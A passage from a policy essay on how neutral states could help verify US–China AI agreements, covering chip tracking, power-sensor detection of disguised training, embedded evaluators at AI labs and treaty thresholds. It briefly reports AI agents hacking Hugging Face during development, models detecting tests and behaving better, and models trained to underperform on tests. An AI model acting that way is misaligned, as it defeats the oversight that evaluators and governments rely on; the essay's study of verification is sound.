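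B can sign without complete confidence in the inspector. If B would lose the same 54 points from a leak that A would gain, B is better off signing if it thinks the chance of a leak is below about 27 per cent. False alarms can do as much damage as leaks. Suppose the inspector has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a violation at each inspection, and A retaliates as if the report were true. With monthly inspections, an honest B has a 46 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year, and the agreement is then worth less than 2 points to it.

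Inspection would also have to be better if a monopoly were possible. If B could gain 300 points by cheating undetected, A would need an 87.5 per cent chance of catching it, which the inspector in the example would only just provide.

Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq. A neutral AI inspectorate would have to keep its secrets from both American and Chinese intelligence, which would be hard for a small country. It would also have to be "exploitation averse" in Kydd's sense.

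Rivals can sometimes get a yes-or-no answer about each other's compliance without a third party. American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sealed box that Britain and Norway developed for warheads uses the same principle.

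### Locating chips and data centres

Inspectors have to know where AI chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple method that governments could use immediately. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most rigorous audits, which would include short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring designed to detect deception, are not yet feasible.

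Chips could also prove their location remotely. Trusted servers in known places would message a chip and time its signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Because this method reveals only a rough location, it is easier for a government to accept. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, which existing chips probably do not protect well enough against a determined state. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), enforcing American export controls would be a good way to test such methods before an international agreement relied on them.

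A third state could count chips and run some of the timing servers. Singapore or the United Arab Emirates could start with data centres on their own territory, but their inspectors would need an invitation to enter one in the United States or China. Tracking new chips from the factory would depend more on American allies, because they control most of the supply chain.

### Checking what a training run did

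Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can use what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator logs everything its chips do, and the inspectors check enough of the log to show that the unchecked chip time is too short for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If a forbidden run would take 1 million chip-hours, the inspectors have to account for more than 6.2 million, or about 86 per cent.

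Inspectors could check declared work by rerunning part of it and comparing the results. But this requires a data centre that both the United States and China trust with their code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A neutral state might be a natural host, but the data centre would hold secrets from both powers, making it an extremely attractive target for spies.

Measuring electricity is much less intrusive. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its activity. A detector learned what permitted work looked like, such as answering users' requests, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring it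 caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds. Earlier detectors that learned from examples of training did well overall but were much worse at spotting some disguises that were not among those examples.

The experiment used a very small model and did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adapted. The method also depends on an honest, complete recording of permitted work. If the operator can corrupt that recording, the detector may miss forbidden training.

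Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if that frequency held, 10,000 chips would produce over a thousand false alarms an hour. Inspectors could therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, but not as grounds for an accusation. They would also have to combine readings from many chips, since a large training run would involve thousands of them at once.

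Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering a user sends out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips and think the limits would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

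*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording "fingerprints" of all the data entering and leaving a cluster. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data, so changing the data would change the code. An operator could then show that its log matched the traffic, without both sides having to trust the same processor. However, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that one of the unsolved problems in an existing plan for verifying frontier training is building network taps that can keep up with a data centre's full speed.

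Power sensors are probably the best of these tools for a third state. They stay outside the chip and reveal much less about a model than its code would, and a neutral team could install and maintain them.

### Confirming safety tests

An agreement might require developers to show that a model has passed certain safety tests before they release it. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer tested the same model it plans to release, that neither side used the test to steal information, and that the test measured something useful.

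Engineers have made some progress on the first two problems. Some AI chips have a sealed area that runs only software both sides have approved, so the developer can keep the model's weights secret and the tester can keep the questions secret. A digital fingerprint can show whether the tested and released models are the same. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of these tools soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

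The tests themselves are a bigger problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. AI researchers have no comparable way to show that a model will not cause harm. A pass might mean that the model is safe, that the test was too easy, or that the model detected the test and behaved better than usual.

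Testing only the finished model may also catch problems too late. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An inspector who arrived just before release would have missed this. A third state with good researchers could run the tests, but it would need staff inside the company for months to catch problems early.

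### Finding undeclared sites

A country that wanted to cheat might do so in an undeclared data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think finding such sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. They measure a site's size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

Satellites can usually detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, because it uses around 10 megawatts of electricity and has distinctive cooling equipment. Below that size, sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Inspectors could not rule out that a government had hidden a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although sites near the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

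Sales records, building permits and whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI used such sources to trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres later.

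A neutral state could use satellite images to look for large data centres without the host country's permission, and publish a register of those it found. A private research group has already done much of this work from public sources. But the United States and China have far better intelligence services, and each would rely mainly on its own to find a hidden site.

| Task | What inspectors would measure | How ready the methods are | Could a third state do it? |
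|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Chip counts, movements and reply times | Counting is ready, but remote checks need more secure chips | Yes, if the host lets it in |
| Checking training | Logs, electricity, network traffic and sample reruns | Mostly at the laboratory stage | Yes for sensors, but reruns require both powers' secrets |
| Confirming safety tests | Whether it is the right model, and how it performs | Basic tools exist, but the tests are weak | Yes, if it has the experts |
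| Finding undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records and tips | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Partly, though the two powers have better intelligence |

### Guarantees built into the chips

Inspectors would need less access if a device monitored each AI chip. Engineers have proposed attaching a small secure processor to each chip and enclosing both in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could compare the chip's activity with the operator's log, or stop the chip from connecting to other chips in a forbidden way. If someone tampered with the case, the device would disable itself. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

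Both powers would have to trust this processor. In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider three ways to design it. Governments could adopt an existing commercial design, but manufacturers usually build those to withstand less serious threats and are under pressure to release products quickly. The two sides could design a new one together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it much harder to slip in a hidden weakness. Or each bloc could make its own processor, and every device could contain both and lock if they disagreed.

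The two-processor design is particularly important for neutral states because it would reduce the need for them. The United States and China would each trust their own processor, so neither would need a neutral manufacturer. Other countries could trust the device as long as they did not think the two powers were colluding. The powers would still need an enclosure that both trusted, though they could put one side's enclosure inside the other's.

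Someone would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, representatives from each bloc on site, and tests by somebody other than the manufacturer. Laboratories might closely examine one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 altered devices, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. It would offer very little protection against a single altered device, which might be enough to steal a model.

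A neutral state could run one of the testing laboratories, but the Crypto AG affair gives the United States and China good reason to send their own engineers to watch the tests. Millions of existing chips would lack the new processor, so inspectors would still have to visit data centres for years.

### Mutual inspection, an agency or neutral inspectors

When rivals have agreed to inspections, they have nearly always inspected each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties did the inspecting 95 per cent of the time. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

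MIRI's draft agreement follows this tradition. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several well-known models from 2025 exceed the higher limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

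MIRI expects neither of the two powers to trust the other, so its draft also lets each check compliance independently. The Council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but the draft keeps it small so that members can change the rules quickly. Neutral states would mostly follow rules that others made. This arrangement is realistic about who has power over AI, but it exposes the two powers to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. MIRI acknowledges that verification might leak sensitive information and argues that the danger of superintelligence justifies the risk.

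The draft's limits would also be hard to enforce. Satellites may miss a site with the power of several thousand H100s, but MIRI wants to prohibit unmonitored groups of more than 16. To detect smaller groups, it relies on intelligence agencies, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and chip tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten say their study does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

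Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral treaties used an international agency's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for bilateral ones. Mutual inspection becomes unmanageable with a hundred members, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The researchers propose a new AI agency that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors when the readings looked wrong. These inspections would be automatic, because governments seldom accuse a country that a great power protects.

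An AI inspection agency would struggle to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The agency would also have to keep revising its procedures, since AI changes much faster than chemical weapons. Its staff would presumably include Americans and Chinese, which would bring back some of the worries about spying.

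A small inspectorate from two or three neutral states would avoid that problem, and the United States and China could set it up without persuading a hundred other governments. But it would face the same shortage of experts. Its home governments might also depend on American chips or Chinese trade, so either power could pressure them. If a data centre's operator denied the inspectors access, they could do no more than the Swedes and Swiss did in Korea.

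For an agreement between two countries, the most promising arrangement may be to divide the work between the rivals and a neutral team. American and Chinese engineers would jointly design the sensors and each take some apart. Neutral inspectors would install the rest, enter the buildings and pass on only the agreed result. Both powers would keep using satellites and spies to look for hidden sites. The neutral team would do the job for which the rivals' own staff are least acceptable, and neither power would have to rely on it for everything.

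### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two American companies admitted outside evaluators without a treaty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic had committed to stronger outside assessment a month earlier. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions but could remove sensitive information.

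METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain which of them depended on redacted evidence.

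Readers therefore got something close to the yes-or-no report in the earlier example. They learned what METR had concluded but could not check most of the best evidence, and METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. This may be enough for people who already trust METR, but a Chinese official would have to rely on an American organisation's reading of ambiguous evidence from an American company.

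OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to see whether its models try to undermine human control. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

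Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for acting voluntarily, but also thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

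In these pilots, private evaluators entered leading companies within weeks, whereas Cold War governments argued for years over a few visits. These evaluators already employ people who can test frontier models, which many foreign ministries do not. But the companies chose whom to admit and agreed to the terms voluntarily. A treaty inspector would need the right to return even when the company or its government had something to hide.

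The evaluators were also looking for dangerous behaviour and faster AI research, not checking whether a country had stayed under an agreed limit. A neutral state could hire such people to check compliance under its own authority, perhaps pairing American evaluators with Chinese ones. It would have to pay them well and ensure that neither the companies nor the two governments could end their contracts.

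### What a neutral state could fund now

A neutral state could start by funding research on power sensors, because Kimpson has tested them on only one chip. Researchers need to test the sensors on large clusters running much bigger models, and have skilled opponents try to fool them. Network taps that can keep up with a data centre's full traffic are also worth funding.

Open designs for secure processors would be another good investment. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish their designs for anyone to examine. Such projects usually have little money, and a government could easily fund them. Tamper-resistant cases may need even more attention, because engineers know less about proving that a physical barrier works than about checking software. Scher and Thiergart warn that mutually trusted data centres and secure processors take years to develop.

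American and Chinese researchers might be willing to help. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety research by whether cooperation might improve dangerous capabilities, reveal secrets or give a rival the chance to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable. It cites as a precedent the joint American–Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988, which needed no third party. American and Chinese AI researchers already publish together often, so a neutral host would be useful mainly if politics or visas kept them apart.

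Britain, a NATO member, has funded early work on chip guarantees through ARIA. A neutral state's first pilot could be small, since MIRI estimates that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Switzerland or Singapore could install sensors in a public computing centre, ask American and Chinese teams to try to hide forbidden training from the sensors, and publish how often the teams succeeded. The organisers should agree in advance to withhold details that would help a real cheat. If the sensors worked, the next step would be a commercial data centre, where the inspectors would have to show they could keep a company's secrets.

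## Differences between frontier AI and nuclear weapons that matter to a broker

The states that might broker an AI agreement buy much of their AI technology from the United States and China, and either country could cut off its supplies. If Switzerland or Singapore tested power sensors in a public computing centre, for example, the chips there would very probably be American. The eight non-aligned members of the ENDC did not rely on American or Soviet nuclear weapons to run their banks or hospitals, so they could propose limits on those weapons without endangering anything they used every day.

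### Chips, clouds and signatures

Two groupings now compete for these states, the American-led Pax Silica and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the 29 countries that founded WAICO in July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Vietnam, Brunei and Iran signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

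| Candidate | What it depends on | What it has joined |
|---|---|---|
| India | Foreign chips and frontier models | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration |
| Singapore | Data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration; considering WAICO |
| Switzerland | American chips | Neither WAICO nor the San Francisco Declaration |
| Brazil | Foreign technology companies, and American licences for advanced chips | WAICO, as a founder |
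| United Arab Emirates | American chips, models and data-centre partners | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration |

India joined Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group, on the sidelines of the AI summit it hosted in February, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. At the same time, it was seeking Chinese and American support for a common text. India has a very large pool of AI engineers, but Tran acknowledges that it does not lead in advanced hardware or frontier models.

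India, Singapore, Qatar and the Emirates went further on 15 November, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and five of its allies and partners. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the signatories describing themselves as "aligned partners". They agreed to protect sensitive AI technologies from theft and hostile acquisition, and proposed five working groups. They also criticised "non-market policies and practices", a phrase Western governments commonly use about China.

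Switzerland has kept more distance, but it is not self-sufficient. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reported that export rules announced by the outgoing Biden administration in January 2025 threatened the country's supply of advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped the rules that May. Swiss universities released their own open model, Apertus, the same year. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the national AI institute behind it can use the Alps supercomputer. But Alps runs on Nvidia chips. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the Swiss technical university EPFL, told Swissinfo that controlling every level of the supply chain is "completely impossible" for a small country.

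Brazil joined the other grouping, the China-led WAICO. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) describes Brazil's membership as a hedge between the United States and China. The Gulf states have split. Oman is a founding member of WAICO, according to TV BRICS, while the Emirates are the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build very large data centres.

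Neither grouping demands much of its members yet. Bean defends Pax Silica in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but concedes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. In November, nearly four months after the signing, China became the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement (Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026)).

Brazil and Mexico were among the eight non-aligned states at the Geneva disarmament talks in the 1960s, even though they had a defence pact with the United States. But that pact did not cover the nuclear weapons under discussion, whereas Pax Silica and WAICO are both about AI. Beijing could reasonably ask whether Singapore can inspect Chinese data centres impartially after promising Washington to help keep sensitive technology from hostile actors. Washington could ask a similar question about Brazil.

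### Room to bargain

Tran argues that states between the two powers gain influence because each power fears pushing them towards the other. South Korea is the best example. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix had large factories there. Seoul obtained waivers that let both companies keep supplying those factories with American equipment. Washington granted the waivers partly because South Korea makes most of the world's memory chips.

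The Emirates also bargained well. According to Chatham House, they used their money, energy and location to obtain advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network. It considers them dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

In both cases a government won better terms for itself, which is not the same as helping rivals to agree. Those gains can also make a government more cautious, because it has more to lose. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the South Korean waivers. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts. A mediating state whose hospitals or ministries relied on those models would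 have had a strong reason to avoid annoying Washington.

States that try to keep ties with both sides may also face suspicion and pressure to choose one. Chatham House counts Singapore among the countries best able to combine suppliers, but warns that doing so may make them all suspicious. Its earlier commentary, *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025), describes Washington and large American companies trying to force countries to choose between American and Chinese technology.

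The business ties that make a country dependent raise doubts about its impartiality, but they also make it better informed. Fey and Ramsay's work suggests that a mediator needs information of its own, and a country with data centres, customers and officials in contact with both sides can gather some. Singapore, for example, probably knows more about how Chinese companies rent American chips than a fully independent country would.

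This exchange may be acceptable for hosting and drafting, since negotiators can change venues or reject a draft, but it is much less acceptable for inspection. A state offering inspectors would need to protect itself against pressure beforehand, for example by stockpiling chips or getting both powers to promise not to restrict its supplies while the inspectors were working. The two powers would give up little by making that promise if they wanted the inspections to succeed.

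### Do both powers want to limit the spread?

By the time the non-aligned states negotiated over the NPT, the two superpowers wanted the same basic result, but it had taken them time to reach that point. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until 1959, and the United States spent years protecting its plans for nuclear sharing in NATO. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, hardened American opinion. Three months later a presidential panel under Roswell Gilpatric urged much stronger efforts to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

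The American government is currently restricting China's access to chips, but it wants other countries to use more American AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States must "ensure American-led systems are the global default".

In the 1950s, the United States promoted civilian nuclear exports through Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme while opposing the spread of nuclear weapons. Those policies could coexist because a power reactor is not a bomb, and inspectors can count the reactor material that might be used to make one. A frontier model has no separate civilian version, because the skills that help a chemist plan a useful experiment may also help someone plan a dangerous one.

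A developer that keeps a model's weights can at least monitor its customers and refuse some requests, but anyone who downloads published weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. American policy mostly spreads access to models that companies still control, though some American developers publish weights too. Many leading Chinese developers publish theirs, which wins foreign users even where the developers lack the chips to serve them.

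The best open-weight models are now close to the frontier. Tran cites an estimate that they trail closed models by five to twelve months on benchmarks, and the gap may have narrowed since. In September 2026, Brookings described Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain.

A delay of a few months could still be valuable. If a closed model can find a serious flaw in hospital software, its developer has those months to help hospitals fix the flaw before criminals can download a model with the same ability. But an agreement to protect closed weights would achieve little more than this delay unless it also covered open release. A rule on open release would currently restrict China more, so Beijing has less reason to want it than Moscow had to want the NPT.

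This makes a general limit on spread much harder to broker. A narrower limit looks more promising, because neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can guide them through making a biological weapon. An attack with an open-weight model could change policy quickly, particularly if the victims were Chinese. In the meantime, a neutral state could keep a modest draft ready, as Ireland did before 1961.

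### Who would sit at the table?

Soviet and American diplomats in Geneva represented the governments that owned the nuclear weapons, whereas an American diplomat negotiating over AI would represent a government that owns few of the leading models and may know less about them than the companies that build them. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the American armed forces once led technological change and passed their inventions to industry, but now depend much more on what private companies invent.

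*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as able to change global security faster than states can design regulations. The laboratories decide whether and how to release advanced models, and no private company made comparable decisions about the hydrogen bomb. As arms control scholars, Shaw, Herzog and Potter are especially concerned about these decisions because they can affect the risk from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

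A broker that negotiates directly with companies would still need governments, because only governments can apply one rule to every developer in their territory. A company can promise only its own behaviour, and it may abandon a promise that hurts its business when a competitor refuses to match it. OpenAI cannot stop the US government from training a model, and Alibaba cannot make promises for Huawei. The US government can also act quickly against a developer when it wants to, as the June order to Anthropic showed.

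Trust in companies is also low. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts about who should help govern AI. The experts ranked companies lowest, mainly because of their profit motive and lack of transparency, although companies have the necessary expertise and control the models. They trusted academics and civil society groups most but thought these groups had little power. The researchers recommend involving the people who develop models, not just the companies' policy staff.

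Engineers are well suited to advise on technical questions. A policy adviser may not know whether a data centre can log all its work without slowing down, while an engineer can probably explain what would break. But commercial interests may bias the engineer's answer, and McNamara makes a similar point about expert communities in general. Nuclear scientists mostly worked on government programmes, whereas AI experts often have a financial interest in the technology they are asked to judge.

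Negotiators faced a version of this problem with chemical weapons. Private factories make chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, so a ban needed inspections of commercial plants. In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for officials and chemical companies from around the world, and the industry's representatives backed a ban. Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention three years later. Australia was an American ally, but a neutral state could have organised the same conference.

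For AI, a broker could run two sets of talks. Engineers from American and Chinese developers would work out what inspectors can measure and what information each measurement would reveal. The two governments would then decide which limits to accept. Singapore's 2026 meeting already included staff of Huawei, Alibaba and American laboratories, though no US federal agency took part. Private ownership lets a broker begin before the governments are ready, which Sweden could do only through seismologists. But companies that dislike an agreement can also delay it by lobbying their governments to weaken or reject it.

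### Nine years and eight months

Frank Aiken explained his first draft to the General Assembly in October 1958 and signed the NPT in July 1968. At that pace, a proposal made today would become a treaty in late summer 2036.

Many AI forecasters expect decisive changes long before then. Ebner and colleagues, citing a 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, call the next few years a critical juncture in the race between AI capabilities and the rules that govern them. In their own project, they look ahead only to 2030.

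Forecasts of this kind are uncertain, but even if they are wrong by several years, a treaty on Ireland's schedule could come too late. Even without a dramatic advance, the models that the treaty was meant to control would spread much sooner. If open-weight models stay within a year of the best closed ones, then by the end of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best.

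The Cold War record also includes much quicker results:

| Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's papers on seismic monitoring, March 1976 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, September 1996 | 20 years 6 months |
| Ireland's first draft, October 1958 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 9 years 8 months |
| Draft resolution on a Latin American zone, November 1962 | Treaty of Tlatelolco, February 1967 | 4 years 3 months |
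| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Convention on early notification, September 1986 | 5 months |
| President Bush's withdrawal of many short-range nuclear weapons, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev's matching announcement, 5 October 1991 | 8 days |

The quickest treaty in the table followed the Chernobyl disaster and dealt with communication. Governments also already had a text to adapt, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in January 1985. A neutral state could write similar guidelines for AI incidents now, whether or not Washington and Beijing asked for them.

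The United States and the Soviet Union needed even less outside help to agree on the hotline. Their delegates to the ENDC signed the agreement in Geneva, but the eight non-aligned members had no part in it. In 1991 the two presidents acted without a treaty. Each announced what his own country would do and invited the other to follow, although neither side could properly verify the other's withdrawals.

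McNamara recommends Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction for AI, in which one government takes a small step on its own and invites its rival to match it. If the rival does, the first government takes a larger step. The United States might, for instance, publish the results of its safety tests for one dangerous skill and ask China to do the same. Each step is small enough that either side can stop without much harm.

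If one side takes a first step, the other may not respond. The United States kept testing after Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985. A broker could make a response slightly more likely by suggesting a first step of roughly equal value to both sides and publicly recording whether each had taken it. But each government would still decide whether to act, so the broker would have a minor role.

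Governments can also act quickly without a broker. The United States issued its remote-access rule without asking Malaysia or Singapore, and both the United States and China can regulate their own developers without a treaty. Such measures can reduce some dangers sooner than diplomacy can, but they cannot reassure a rival, because the government that made a rule can quietly relax it.

The speed of AI development therefore hurts brokers whose main contribution is patient negotiation among many states, and helps those that have done their technical work in advance. A government that expects to win the race within two years may also be tempted to keep talking without conceding anything.

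### Where would a limit begin?

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it can never count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however many warheads it builds. The rule is arbitrary and India considers it unjust, but it makes each country's status clear.

Dangerous AI ability has no comparable starting date. One model may give a biologist slightly better advice than a search engine, its successor may correct some laboratory mistakes, and a later one may guide a beginner through most of the work. Experts can reasonably disagree about when this help becomes unacceptable. Tran adds that governments find it hard even to agree on what "safe" means when nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour.

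Nuclear diplomats also dealt with unclear thresholds. The NPT bans the manufacture of nuclear weapons without saying when manufacture begins. A country can learn to enrich uranium, stockpile it and stop just short of a bomb. Inspectors therefore measure amounts of nuclear material, which is simpler. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

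Governments and campaigners have tried to use training compute in the same way, but have chosen very different thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law on frontier developers starts at 10²⁶. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴. A model that took 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train would be banned under MIRI's draft but fall below both the European and Californian thresholds.

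Even an agreed figure would become outdated. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics and weapon design, which change slowly, while AI researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then after four years a developer could stay under a ceiling of 10²⁴ and still produce a model that would originally have taken about 8 × 10²⁵. To keep the original limit on ability, governments would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level at which monitoring now begins in MIRI's draft.

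An agreement could instead forbid the release of any model that passes a test for a dangerous skill. This is closer to what governments fear, but the result of the test depends on who runs it and how hard they try to bring out the skill. Developers might also train a model to do badly on the test.

The lack of a natural threshold makes a broker's job harder because cheating is harder to prove and each power can favour the definition that restricts its rival. A compute ceiling would restrict American developers more, since they have more chips, while a rule on open-weight release would mainly restrict Chinese ones. But a broker could trade one rule for the other by putting both in one draft, so that each side gave up something, as the neutral drafters at Madrid did when they combined human rights with military security.

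Definitions also suit small technical groups, as Sweden's seismologists showed. Ebner and colleagues found that shared risk categories and incident reporting systems were among the most feasible forms of near-term cooperation, partly because they do not require countries to reveal sensitive details. A neutral state could convene a panel to revise the definitions every six months, which is much faster than amending a treaty. The two governments would still have to decide whether revisions take effect automatically. If either could block a revision, the definitions would soon stop matching the technology.

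### What arms control scholars would keep

Some experts think these differences make nuclear comparisons a distraction. McNamara summarises their worry that officials facing something new will rely on a familiar model and neglect the rules AI needs. Some also consider the comparison alarmist, because a failure in an AI system that helps run a country's infrastructure could be serious without threatening human survival.

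McNamara replies that the comparison has been too narrow. People usually debate whether AI is like a bomb or needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They pay less attention to the habits that made nuclear rivalry safer, such as matching small concessions, consulting experts across borders and treating some conduct as shameful. States could adopt these habits for AI even if it does not resemble uranium.

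The point about matching concessions is convincing because it concerns how rivals behave. The argument about shame is weaker, because the taboo against using nuclear weapons developed after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what they did, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. McNamara's evidence for the influence of experts is also weaker now. The 2024 paper cites President Biden's October 2023 order, which made some safety requirements binding on AI companies, as a policy that experts helped bring about, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

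Shaw and colleagues' concern about model releases suggests a more specific use of existing arms control. Diplomats may struggle to define dangerous AI, but they have already defined some of the weapons it could help people make. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lists particular chemicals. Negotiators could start with a rule against releasing models that substantially help people make those chemicals, and ask experts to decide how much help is substantial. Switzerland, Singapore, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates all belong to the convention, as do the United States and China, so any of them could raise the subject at its headquarters in The Hague.
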